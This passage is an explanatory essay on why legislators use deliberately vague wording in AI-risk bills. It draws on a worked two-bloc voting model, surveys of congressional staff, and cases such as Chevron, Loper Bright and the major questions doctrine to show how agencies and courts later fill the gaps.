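# Strategic ambiguity in passing AI risk legislation

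## What does it mean for a law to be ambiguous on purpose?

Strategic ambiguity in legislation means leaving a law's wording open on purpose so that people who disagree can support the same text. Legislators who share a broad goal but differ over how far to pursue it can all vote for a phrase such as "reasonable precautions", each expecting an interpretation they can accept. This leaves the disagreement to whoever applies the law later. Defenders consider the practice necessary to pass anything in a divided legislature. Critics worry that officials and lawyers will then continue the dispute out of public view, and that the law's purpose will be lost in the process.

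The US Congress wrote environmental, financial and biotechnology statutes in this way long before anyone proposed a law on artificial intelligence. The practice matters for AI because a bill normally needs votes from legislators who disagree about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. Some find the danger urgent, while others find it speculative or think that rules would make their country lose its lead in AI. The damage could come through misuse, for instance if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of human control, if an AI system acted in ways that its operators did not choose and could not stop. Bills on this risk usually target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

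### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

Courts and lawyers often call any unclear text "ambiguous". Linguists separate three properties that the everyday word runs together.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Chicken" can mean only a young broiler, or it can also include an old stewing hen, and a famous contract case depended on which meaning applied. *Ambiguity in Law*, by the legal usage writer Bryan Garner, pairs that example with a criminal statute that makes it an offence to "knowingly transport, receive or possess" certain items "in violation of this act". If "knowingly" applies to the whole phrase, defendants must have known they were breaking the act. If it applies only to the verbs, they can be guilty without knowing that, which makes the crime broader.

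A term is vague when it has a blurred boundary. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measuring will settle the matter (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Vagueness*). The encyclopedia's entry *Law and Language* gives a legal example, contrasting a ban on "careless driving" with a speed limit. Carelessness takes too many forms for any single measurable limit to cover, so legislators choose an abstract standard and leave drivers, police and judges to work out what it requires. Some standards are much vaguer than others. Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, argues that disputes over words like "reasonable" and "neglect" run deep because each word combines several considerations with no common unit. "Reasonable care" in releasing an AI model would be vague in this way, since it would combine the cost of testing,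 the delay, and the likelihood and size of a harm that may never have happened before.

Generality is how much a term covers, whether or not its boundaries are clear. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, illustrates it with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. If a town had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the ban would not have covered the first motor car a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have, even though nobody on the council had imagined a car. A well-known statutory example is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating because of sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) held that this wording covers firing someone for being gay or transgender, whatever legislators expected in 1964. The majority reasoned that unforeseen applications show that a rule is broad, not that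 it is ambiguous.

General words still have limits. In 1931 the same court refused to apply a 1919 statute on stolen motor vehicles to an airplane, because in everyday speech at the time "vehicle" meant something that moved on land.

A word can be ambiguous, vague and general at once. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person. In the second sense it is vague, because nobody can say exactly what day childhood ends. It is also general, because it covers girls and boys. A speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which sense she meant, but she can't make the ordinary word mean "under eighteen" just by intending it. She has to replace the ordinary meaning with a more precise rule. Legislators can therefore usually fix an ambiguity with one line of definition, so if the drafters knew of one and left it in, somebody probably preferred it that way.

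### Delegation, silence and intent

Delegation is a legislature's decision to leave an agency to settle what a law requires. A law can delegate clearly. For example, "The Administrator shall set the limit by rule" leaves the limit open but makes clear who will set it. The legal publisher Nolo's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. (1984) Definition* distinguishes this express delegation from implicit delegation, in which judges infer from a gap in the text that Congress meant the agency to fill it. Philosophers dispute whether vague words delegate power by themselves. Roy Sorensen has argued that vague words have no value as a way to delegate power. Asgeirsson replies that lawmakers sometimes do better to pass a vague law, which gives agencies and courts a limited power to make law, than to draw a crude bright line or work out a complicated precise one.

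A law is silent on a point when it doesn't mention it. In its 1984 *Chevron* decision, the Supreme Court grouped silence with ambiguity in the phrase "silent or ambiguous" (reproduced by the National Constitution Center) and treated them alike. They can work quite differently. If a general rule already covers a case, silence about that case changes nothing. The *Bostock* majority denied that there is any "canon of donut holes" by which Congress creates an exception by failing to mention something. If no general rule covers the case, silence leaves people free. For example, a law that required developers to test each model before selling it, and didn't mention models a company keeps for its own use, would not require the company to test those.

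None of this shows whether the openness was deliberate. The *Bostock* majority listed possible reasons why later Congresses never added sexual orientation to Title VII. Some members may have thought the existing words were sufficient, others may have seen the implication and hoped nobody would notice it, and others may never have considered the question. Broad wording can even come from a bill's opponent. On some accounts, Representative Howard Smith put "sex" into the 1964 bill hoping to sink it. Evidence of strategic ambiguity therefore has to come from outside the text, such as from earlier drafts, rejected amendments, or what members told each other and the press.

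### Two devices

Legislators can use two kinds of ambiguity to seek support from people who disagree about AI. With open operative text, they leave unclear the parts of the law that create duties, powers and penalties. With indirect framing, they present a provision against catastrophe as serving another purpose, such as security, transparency or standards. Indirect framing mostly affects the title, the opening statement of purpose and the publicity, so the duties can still be as strict as legislators want.

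An invented clause, written four ways, keeps the two apart.

| | Catastrophe named | Another purpose named |
|---|---|---|
| Clear duty | To prevent AI systems from causing mass death, no developer may release a model that cost over $100 million to train until a federal laboratory certifies that it gives no usable instructions for making a listed pathogen. | To keep laboratory secrets out of foreign hands, no developer may release a model that cost over $100 million to train until a federal laboratory certifies that it gives no usable instructions for making a listed pathogen. |
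| Open duty | To prevent AI systems from causing mass death, the developer of an advanced model shall take reasonable care before releasing it. | To keep laboratory secrets out of foreign hands, the developer of an advanced model shall take reasonable care before releasing it. |

Clarity is a matter of degree, and even "usable" has borderline cases. But a developer would have to do much the same under either version of the clear duty. The two versions of the open duty could require different things, because judges often turn to a law's purpose when its wording doesn't settle a question.

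A British case reported in 1951, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, shows a court using a law's purpose to interpret an unclear word. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down a road when every "vehicle" on a road needed pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that the regulations existed partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage, so the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the act.

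If a judge reasoned in the same way about the clause in the bottom right of the table, "reasonable care" would mean care with secrets, and a developer who guarded them well but ignored the danger of a pandemic might have met the duty. Asgeirsson defends this reasoning on principle, arguing that judges should often settle borderline cases by the reasons lawmakers sincerely offered during the legislative process, partly out of respect for the bargain that produced the law. A sponsor who kept quiet about catastrophe would not have offered its prevention as a reason. Each device therefore carries its own risk, and using both adds another, because judges would otherwise have used the missing purpose to interpret the open words.

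### From bill to rule

A US federal bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. It then goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, rewrite the text, and decide whether to send it on. Most bills get no further. A bill that does needs a majority in each chamber, and the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate first. Both chambers must pass identical text, so they have to negotiate any differences in wording. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. State bills follow a similar path, with the governor in place of the president. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these points.

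After a law is enacted, agencies and courts take over. The agency in charge typically publishes a draft regulation, takes public comments, and then issues and enforces a final version. Anyone the regulation harms can ask a court to strike it down.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 set requirements for states that had not met national air quality standards, and those requirements depended on the term "stationary source". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a definition that let a whole plant count as one source. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chevron Deference* (2017), the group argued that a plant or any single component of it should count if it emitted more than 100 tons of pollutant. An appeals court ruled against the agency, but in 1984, seven years after Congress voted, a unanimous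 Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the opinion that the EPA's reading was a reasonable accommodation of "manifestly competing interests". In 2024 the court overruled the rule of deference it had announced in that case, so an agency's reading of an open phrase now carries less weight than it did when Congress wrote most of the older statutes.

### What to ask of a statute

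Four questions bring out what open wording did to a law:

1. What did the legislators leave open, and why?
2. Who filled the gap: an agency, the courts, the regulated companies, or nobody?
3. In which direction did they fill it, towards a stricter law or a looser one?
4. Did the legislature have to come back and settle the matter itself?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on computer crime, is ambiguous by accident, so it is not an example of strategic ambiguity. The act makes it a crime to use a computer in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Federal appeals courts disagreed for years over whether that included breaking a website's or an employer's rules of use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took the narrower view, partly because the broad one would have made millions of ordinary people criminals. The courts therefore filled the gap with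 the looser rule, without waiting for Congress. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents the act as a well-meant answer to a narrow problem that came to govern far more conduct as people's use of computers changed.

Showing that open wording helped a law pass requires some evidence that clearer wording would have failed. For example, a more precise draft may have failed, or members with decisive votes may have said they voted yes because of the softer phrase. The presence of vague words in a law that passed is not enough, since nearly every statute contains some.

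Some evidence supports holding to that standard. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests the common belief that open wording wins wider agreement. It uses language models to simulate readers with different viewpoints judging whether a statement permits each of a set of concrete cases. If a share *x* of the verdicts on a case is favourable, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is zero when everyone agrees and one at an even split. The statement's score is the average over all the cases, so a general rule can score close to zero if everyone agrees that it applies. In online consultations on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, statements with higher scores won no more support across opposing camps. In a British experiment on political topics, they drew fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm ones, while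 opposition barely changed. The evidence is modest, because the simulated readers matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48 on 20 university speech policies) and members of the public voting on statements online differ from legislators trading votes. Still, the results count against assuming that vague wording brings people together.

The second judgment is whether a law was hollowed out, meaning that it stayed in force but constrained conduct much less than its sponsors publicly intended. This requires comparing what the sponsors told their colleagues and the public at the time with what companies had to do some years later. A law doesn't count as hollowed out if its sponsors never promised much, which makes it only a weak law, or if a later legislature repealed it. Indirect framing complicates the comparison, because a sponsor who never mentioned catastrophe made no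 public promise to prevent one. In that case the fair test is the duty she described, whatever she privately hoped it would prevent. If she told the chamber that the reasonable care clause would keep untested models off the market, and five years later developers satisfy it by posting a one-page statement on their websites, the law has been hollowed out.

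## Why would a coalition choose vague words?

A legislator may vote for a phrase such as "reasonable care" without knowing which duty it will impose, because she thinks the odds of getting one she favors are good enough. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* treats this choice as a lottery. Suppose several groups of legislators disagree about a provision and none has a majority. Any clear version loses the votes of the groups that dislike it, and the bill fails. But each group can vote for a vague version if it prefers the gamble to having no law. The essay calls this "probabilistic logrolling", after ordinary logrolling, in which legislators trade votes on different matters.

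### A bargain between two blocs

An invented example shows how the sums work. A bill needs the votes of two blocs, A and B. It would make developers take reasonable care before releasing an advanced AI model. On a strict reading, a developer must have an outside laboratory test the model first. On a loose reading, it only has to publish a safety plan. (Real phrases allow many readings in between, but two keep the arithmetic simple.)

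If the status quo, no law, counts as 0, the strict reading is worth +10 to A, whose members fear a catastrophe, and −6 to B, whose members fear that their country will lose its lead in AI. The loose reading is worth +4 to B, perhaps because a mild national rule helps companies argue against harsher state rules, and −2 to A, because its members expect Congress to consider the subject closed.

If the drafters spell out the strict duty, B votes no. If they spell out the loose one, A votes no. Now let *p* be the chance that whoever interprets "reasonable care" chooses the strict reading. The expected gains from the vague text are:

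- A: 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2
- B: −6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 10*p*

Bloc A gains from the vague bill when *p* is above 1/6, and bloc B gains when *p* is below 0.4. The vague bill therefore passes when *p* is between those values, although each bloc would reject one of the two clear bills.

| Chance of a strict reading | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 3.0 | A votes no |
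| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Passes |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | B votes no |

A may be settling for very little. At *p* = 0.2, it votes for the bill for an expected gain of 0.4, one twenty-fifth of what it would gain from a clear strict law. There is an 80% chance that it ends up with the loose reading, which it likes less than no law. If its members told the public that the bill would bring in outside testing, the law under that reading would not deliver what they promised, and A could have foreseen this when it voted.

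A workable range exists only if the product of the two blocs' possible gains (10 × 4 = 40) exceeds the product of their possible losses (2 × 6 = 12). If B thought outside testing would ruin the industry and valued the strict reading at −30, the product of the losses would be 60. B would then vote yes only if *p* were below about 0.12, while A would still need *p* to be above about 0.17, so no shared estimate would satisfy both.

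Law & Liberty adds a stranger possibility, in which every group votes for the bill while thinking the other side's reading will probably prevail. In the example, A can do this but B can't, because B votes yes only if it thinks the loose reading is more likely than not. If B lost only 3 under the strict reading, it would accept up to about a 0.57 chance of that reading. A could then put the chance at 0.45 and B at 0.55, and both would vote yes while expecting to lose the later argument.

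Congress could instead pass a clear compromise, such as requiring outside tests for only the few largest models. If that were worth 1.6 to A and 1.0 to B, it would serve them exactly as well as the gamble at *p* = 0.3, and better if they dislike risk. So the gamble explains a vague text only where something keeps the blocs from writing a clear middle version. The issue may be hard to split, or nobody may have time to work out the details. The blocs may also disagree about the odds, in which case both can prefer the gamble to any compromise on offer.

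### When both sides expect to win

If each bloc overestimates its chance of getting the reading it wants by 0.1, A votes yes whenever the true chance of a strict reading is above 0.07, and B votes yes whenever it is below 0.5. If each overestimates by 0.25, the bill passes at any true chance up to 0.65. At a true chance of 0.6, for example, B believes the chance is 0.35 and expects to gain 0.5, but its true expected result is a loss of 2.

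If the blocs are more optimistic, their expectations cannot both be met. If A puts the chance of the strict reading at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.2, they expect gains of 7.6 and 2.0, a total of 9.6. But the strict reading gives the two blocs a combined gain of only 4, and the loose reading only 2. This can happen without any deception. Because the wording is vague, the bloc that is mistaken doesn't find out until after the vote.

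The blocs also have some reason to be confident because they can influence the odds. Jarrod Shobe, a law professor who used to draft bills in the House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel, interviewed lawyers there, researchers at the Congressional Research Service and committee staff for *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting* (2014). Committee staff admitted that they sometimes leave a statute ambiguous on purpose and then write the accompanying documents to steer judges towards their own reading. The majority party controls the committee report, which judges commonly treat as the most authoritative of those documents. If A controlled the report and used it to raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.35, A's expected gain would rise from 0.4 to 2.2 and B's would fall from 2.0 to 0.5. B's staff could object, but Shobe thinks it unrealistic to expect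 them to spend hours combing through the majority's report for such passages.

### Credit now, blame later

Legislators also care how a vote looks. They can claim credit on the day a bill passes, years before anyone litigates the wording. With an open phrase, both blocs can tell their voters that they won, and both claims remain believable until a court decides what the phrase means. If passing any bill were worth 1 to each bloc, the range in the example would widen from 0.17–0.40 to about 0.08–0.50.

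Vague wording can also help legislators avoid blame. Law & Liberty describes legislators who want a policy that their constituents would dislike. They leave the provision unclear, let an agency or a judge choose the unpopular reading, and then deny that they meant it. These legislators aren't gambling on the interpretation, because they know what the agency will do.

*Policy Vagueness and Reputational Concern* (Cheng, Deng and Sun, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which politicians who fear blame sometimes prefer to be clear. A leader sends guidance to two local officials, who have policy leanings of their own. Vague guidance lets the officials try different things, which suits a leader who doesn't yet know which policy she wants. It also suits a leader who cares mostly about her image, because she can disown whatever proves unpopular. A leader who cares moderately about both policy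 and image may do better to be clear. If both officials try the same policy and it proves unpopular, voters already think less of her, so she loses little more by going ahead with the policy she wants. The model has no legislature or vote trading, and the paper does not test it on data, so for bills it is only a reason to doubt that fear of blame always favors vagueness.

### Drafters without time or knowledge

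Some wording is unclear because clarifying it takes time, not because of bargaining. Law & Liberty points out that time a legislator spends clarifying a bill is time she can't spend on other bills, constituents or her campaign, and that each additional hour clarifies less than the one before. She stops when the text is clear enough for her purposes, though a judge may need it to be much clearer.

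Shobe separates deliberate ambiguity from two accidental kinds. The first comes from haste or inattention. A US immigration law of 1885, little more than a page long, banned helping foreigners come to the country "to perform labor or service of any kind". It did not define "labor" or "service", and Shobe finds no sign that Congress disagreed about the wording. The second appears when circumstances change after a law passes. In the 1800s, several states passed laws that had officials choose jurors from the registered voters, and the legislators never considered whether that would include women if they gained the vote. When women did, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that such a law let them serve on juries, while the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a similar one still covered only men.

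He argues that accidents of the first kind have become rarer. Over forty years Congress expanded its staff of professional drafters, researchers and committee specialists, so when a modern statute is unclear, it is more likely that somebody wanted it that way or that nobody could have foreseen the problem. If he is right, an unclear clause in a recent bill deserves more suspicion than one from 1885. His evidence comes from interviews, the history of the offices and his own time as a drafter, and some of the people who advise Congress see a greater shortage of staff than he does. Axios' *Post-Chevron, Congress needs to fund itself, group says* (2025) reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, wanted Congress to pay for more committee staff, and for more professional drafters to help members write specific definitions. The Post-Chevron Working Group's *Post Chevron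 Working Group Report* (2025), by a group of twenty senators, includes a primer that teaches members and staff how to spot places where a statute hands discretion to an agency, which suggests that drafters sometimes do this without realizing it.

### What congressional staff say

For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) interviewed 18 lawyers who drafted bills for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Almost all of them confirmed that ambiguity is sometimes deliberate. They valued clear text but thought that deadlines and compromise made some ambiguity inevitable, and they knew that it mainly left decisions to the courts. Nourse and Schacter concluded that legislators care more about "action and agreement" than about the clarity that judges prize. The sample was small, and the committee is unusual because lawyers fill nearly all of its staff posts.

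For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) put 171 questions to 137 congressional staff over five months in 2011 and 2012. The staff came from 26 committees and the two chambers' drafting offices, and 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 for neither. When asked why statutes are ambiguous, 99% accepted the need for consensus as a reason, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% a wish to leave decisions to agencies.

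Those figures show that staff recognise all four reasons, but they can't be used to rank those reasons, because respondents could agree to every one. The 99% would include both a lawyer who had seen one vague compromise in a career and one who saw them every month. Gluck and Bressman also didn't ask staff what they meant by "ambiguity", so the answers may cover blurred terms and mistakes as well as deliberate double meanings.

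The same staff mostly denied that drafters intend agencies to settle major questions. Only 28% said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps on major policy questions, 33% on questions of major political significance and 38% on those of major economic significance, compared with 99% on the details of implementation. One respondent said of the major questions that elected officials "keep all those to themselves", but another admitted that "sometimes you have to punt".

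The lottery shows how these answers can be consistent with the 99% who named consensus, though the two seem to conflict. Neither bloc wants an agency to decide. Each would rather write its own reading into the text and accepts the open phrase because it can't. Most drafters would presumably class catastrophic AI risk as a major question, so they would try to settle it in the text and leave it open only after failing to agree.

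Some respondents reported the opposite pattern, in which disagreement makes a law more precise. About one in eight said that agencies get more room on technical questions, or less on politically controversial ones. One said, "We can draft with less precision where there is more consensus". Another recalled that drafters of a 2008 law on consumer product safety wrote in detail because they knew the agency had problems. The example can produce this pattern too. If B expects the agency to choose the strict reading, B votes against the vague text and demands an exact list of what the agency may do.

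So each bloc's estimate depends heavily on who will run the agency. Of Gluck and Bressman's respondents, 40% said it always or often matters to drafters whether one party holds both Congress and the White House, and another 36% said it sometimes does. Others took a longer view, including one who said, "If you don't think about the next administration, you're a fool." An open phrase can appeal to both parties if each expects to win the next presidential election.

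In the rest of the survey, reported in Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, staff saw themselves as talking mainly to agencies and much less to courts. The survey predates 2024, when the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Staff now have to guess more about judges, whom they know less well. But most of those surveyed did not regard deference as the reason for ambiguity, so its end has probably changed the risks of vague wording more than the motive for using it.

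The 137 were volunteers from a pool of roughly 650, and they tended to be older and to come from higher-ranked law schools than the rest. The more important limitation for the lottery is that they were all staff. Members of Congress rarely draft anything, so Gluck and Bressman chose staff and didn't ask any members, who cast the votes, whether a softer phrase had changed their mind.

### Who pays for an unclear law?

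The calculation so far includes only the two blocs. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, argues that Congress writes too many unclear laws because much of the harm falls on other people. Courts and litigants spend money finding out what a law means, companies can't plan around it, and voters can't tell where their representatives stood. Robinson accepts that unclear wording saves legislators time, permits compromise and leaves room for the unforeseen, but he thinks they weigh these benefits against only part of the harm.

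In the example, the two blocs together expect to gain 2.4 when *p* = 0.2. If the uncertainty left everyone else worse off by 3, the country as a whole would lose 0.6, and the bill would still pass.

Legislators' reputations might still suffer somewhat if, for instance, a court case showed that one side had misled the other about what the words would mean. Shobe doubts that this deters them much. Such a case usually comes years later, when few members notice and many of the staff involved have left Congress.

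Robinson proposes that courts defer to a reasonable interpretation if all of a law's original sponsors and co-sponsors offer it. That would help with oversights, where the sponsors agree about what they meant. It would do less for a deliberate compromise with sponsors from both blocs, because they would never sign the same interpretation. If all the sponsors came from A, B would have a reason to refuse the vague text or to insist on a sponsor of its own. Revolutionary France tried a more drastic and fairly short-lived rule, which required judges to send unclear provisions back to the legislature. While it lasted, a coalition that used vague words to avoid settling a disagreement could expect the disagreement to return to the legislature.

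### The bills that failed

The arithmetic shows that a vague bill can pass where clear ones would fail. It is much harder to tell how often this happens, because the case histories are mostly about bills that became law.

Suppose that over some decade members introduce 1,000 bills with a vague central clause and 1,000 with a clear one, and 30 of each pass. Vague wording made no difference here, but a historian who studies only the 60 laws may well conclude that it helps bills pass, because many of the vague ones will contain a phrase that both sides accepted. She would see the mistake if she also studied the 970 vague bills that failed, but historians rarely write about bills that never left committee. Even if the lottery account is right, some vague bills should fail. When everyone can foresee how an agency will read a phrase, the phrase works much like a clear text, and the bloc that dislikes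 that reading votes no.

The enacted laws can't show what would have happened to clearer versions either. Joseph Grundfest and A.C. Pritchard contend that Congress would not have passed a 1995 law on securities lawsuits without its ambiguous wording, but Congress never voted on a clearer version. Staff interviews don't fill this gap, because a staffer can remember which phrase closed a deal but not how the negotiation would have gone without it.

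Counting failed bills would help, but simply comparing the pass rates of vague and precise bills could mislead in either direction. If sponsors turn to vague words when they are short of votes, vague bills start with worse odds, and the comparison would understate how much the wording helped. But bills that come close to passing also go through far more negotiation than bills that die early. One of Gluck and Bressman's respondents called the version introduced "wildly different" from the one passed. If negotiation tends to make the text vaguer, successful bills will be vaguer than failed ones even when the vagueness won no votes. Researchers could avoid this second problem by comparing bills as introduced, but they would then miss the late compromises that the lottery is supposed to explain.

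A clear draft that failed shortly before a vague one passed is better evidence, but something else may have changed between the two votes, such as a concession in another part of the bill.

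## Who decides what the words mean once the law has passed?

In the United States, an agency usually interprets an open phrase first. A court interprets it next if somebody sues, and a later government may reinterpret it. Suppose Congress has passed the invented bill, which requires developers to take "reasonable care" before releasing an advanced AI model, and has put an agency in charge of it.

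The president's party has an advantage while the agency writes its rule, because the president picks the agency's head. Large developers do too, since they have the engineers and lawyers to respond to a long draft in detail. The agency may also never write a rule, which leaves each developer to decide for itself what reasonable care involves and gives bloc B roughly the loose reading it wanted.

A developer can challenge a strict rule in court by showing what the rule costs it. Someone who thinks a rule is too weak generally has to show a personal injury, which is hard when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Judges would therefore probably hear more complaints that the agency had gone too far than that it had done too little.

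After an election, a new president can have the agency rewrite the rule or enforce it less. Whether the new rule survives in court depends partly on how much judges defer to agencies, and the Supreme Court has changed that standard more than once since 1984.

### Chevron and the bubble

The *Chevron* dispute over "stationary source" was about permits. In areas with dirty air, a company needed one before it built or modified a source. If each boiler is a source, the company needs a permit when a change to one boiler raises its emissions. If the whole plant is a single source, the company can avoid the permit by cutting emissions elsewhere on the site. Regulators called the second reading the "bubble", as though a dome covered the plant and only the air leaving it counted.

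In 1980 the EPA adopted a stricter definition that treated either a plant or a single unit within it as a source. It dropped that definition in 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president. The Environmental Law Reporter (1984) recounts that the appeals court ordered the agency to restore it. The judges admitted that neither the text nor the legislative history settled the question, so they turned to the law's purpose. They thought the bubble, which treats a whole plant as one source, suited programs that keep clean air clean, but not one meant to improve dirty air.

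The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them and gave judges a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress "directly" addressed the precise question. If it did, its answer is final. If the law is silent or ambiguous, the judge must accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. It didn't matter that the EPA had changed its mind. The justices recognized that a gap might come from a bargain like that between A and B, in which neither side can assemble a coalition and both take their chances with the agency, but they thought the reason for the gap was irrelevant.

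Under this rule, open wording favored whoever held the presidency, and a bloc that lost under one president could hope to win under the next. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that agencies' positions shifted with the political winds, but they seem to have shifted less often than the rule allowed. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, Lisa Bressman, who also worked on the survey of congressional staff, and Kevin Stack examined decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington from 2004 onwards. They found that agencies rarely reversed an interpretation once the court had upheld it. The bloc whose allies wrote the first regulation to be upheld could therefore expect to keep it for some time.

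### Powers too large for vague words

The major questions doctrine is an exception to this generosity. When an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance, judges expect Congress to have clearly granted it. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the court ruled that those words did not let the agency push the whole country away from coal. The court had already rejected a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers that rested on a law about "safe and healthful working conditions". In 2023 it refused to let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" the rules.

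Chief Justice John Roberts reviewed these cases in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets presidents "regulate" imports, and the government had collected more than $200 billion. Six justices held that the law did not authorize tariffs, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three used ordinary interpretation. Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), concludes that the doctrine now looks weaker, noting that Barrett described her version of it as ordinary interpretation and that nothing suggests Roberts would have decided differently without it.

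That offers sponsors of an AI bill little comfort. The three dissenters in the tariff case, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wanted an exception for foreign affairs, but all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. A costly domestic rule based on vague words could still face six skeptical justices. The dissenters' position does give sponsors one legal reason to present an AI law as a security measure, since those three might then read it more generously. This might not persuade the others. Roberts rejected any exception for emergency laws and, at least for tariffs, for foreign affairs.

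The doctrine matters most to A if outside testing would cost billions or keep major products off the market. A might then vote for "reasonable care" hoping for an interpretation that judges would accept only if Congress had written it out. Courts have applied the doctrine most harshly to agencies that claim a new power under an old law, so a regulator that applies a recent AI law to AI models straight away should fare somewhat better.

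### Loper Bright

In February 2020, the National Marine Fisheries Service claimed the authority to make fishing boats pay for the federal observers they carried, under a 1976 law that did not clearly provide for it. The resulting cases led the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it.

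The majority argued that an ambiguity does not give an agency the power to interpret the law, because Congress is often ambiguous by accident. It also argued that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed on the day it passed. One of the examples in Justice Elena Kagan's dissent was a law that ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. Someone then had to decide how many sightseeing flights that permitted. She thought Congress would want an expert agency to make such choices, because agencies answer to an elected president.

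Kagan is more persuasive than the majority about the meaning of a clause that legislators left open on purpose. Blocs A and B agreed on "reasonable care" because they had not chosen between its two readings, so it is hard to see how the best reading was fixed when they voted. But the majority has a point about who should choose, because two blocs that couldn't settle what the words required may never have settled who would decide.

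The decision left older rulings in place, including the one on the bubble, but it limited what later governments can do. Under *Chevron*, an agency could sometimes abandon an interpretation even after a court had adopted it. Now, once a court has found the best reading, a new president can't replace it by rewriting the rule. The losing bloc has to persuade Congress to change the law or wait for the courts to overturn that reading.

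### Grants that still carry weight

Congress can still let an agency decide what a term means if it does so openly. A month after *Loper Bright*, law professor Josh Chafetz stressed to a House committee that Congress can give agencies the power to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or regulate "appropriately" or "reasonably" (Chafetz, 2024). The majority in that case cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. Judges check that the agency stayed within the power it was given and reasoned properly, and leave the rest to the agency.

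A small change in drafting can change who decides. If the bill says "developers shall take reasonable care", "reasonable" describes the developers' duty, and a judge may decide what it requires. If it says "developers shall take reasonable care, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation", the Secretary decides first and has a good deal of freedom in doing so. A standard clause letting the agency make necessary rules may not give it that freedom. Judkins, a lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, thinks a general power to make rules won't earn deference from courts by itself, but one that confers some discretion can.

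The Constitution only loosely limits how much power Congress can delegate to agencies. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes on this ground only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers attacked the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The law set no maximum and required only that the money be "sufficient" for purposes it described. Six justices upheld the law. Ballotpedia's *Overview of implications for the administrative state* notes that the court declined that term to revive broad nondelegation challenges. A law letting an agency define reasonable care would very probably survive such a challenge if it gave some statement of the danger to guard against.

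Congress could once make an express grant to an independent commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss, which could reassure a bloc that feared the next president. The U.S. Supreme Court largely removed that option in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled a 1935 precedent and held that presidents can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Similar protections against dismissal at dozens of other commissions are now doubtful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), although the court upheld those of the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day.

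The Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If the law counted vacant seats toward the total, a president who dismissed the opposition's members would leave the commission unable to act. An inactive agency might suit B, but A would be taking a considerable risk because it needs the agency to write a rule.

### When the penalty is severe

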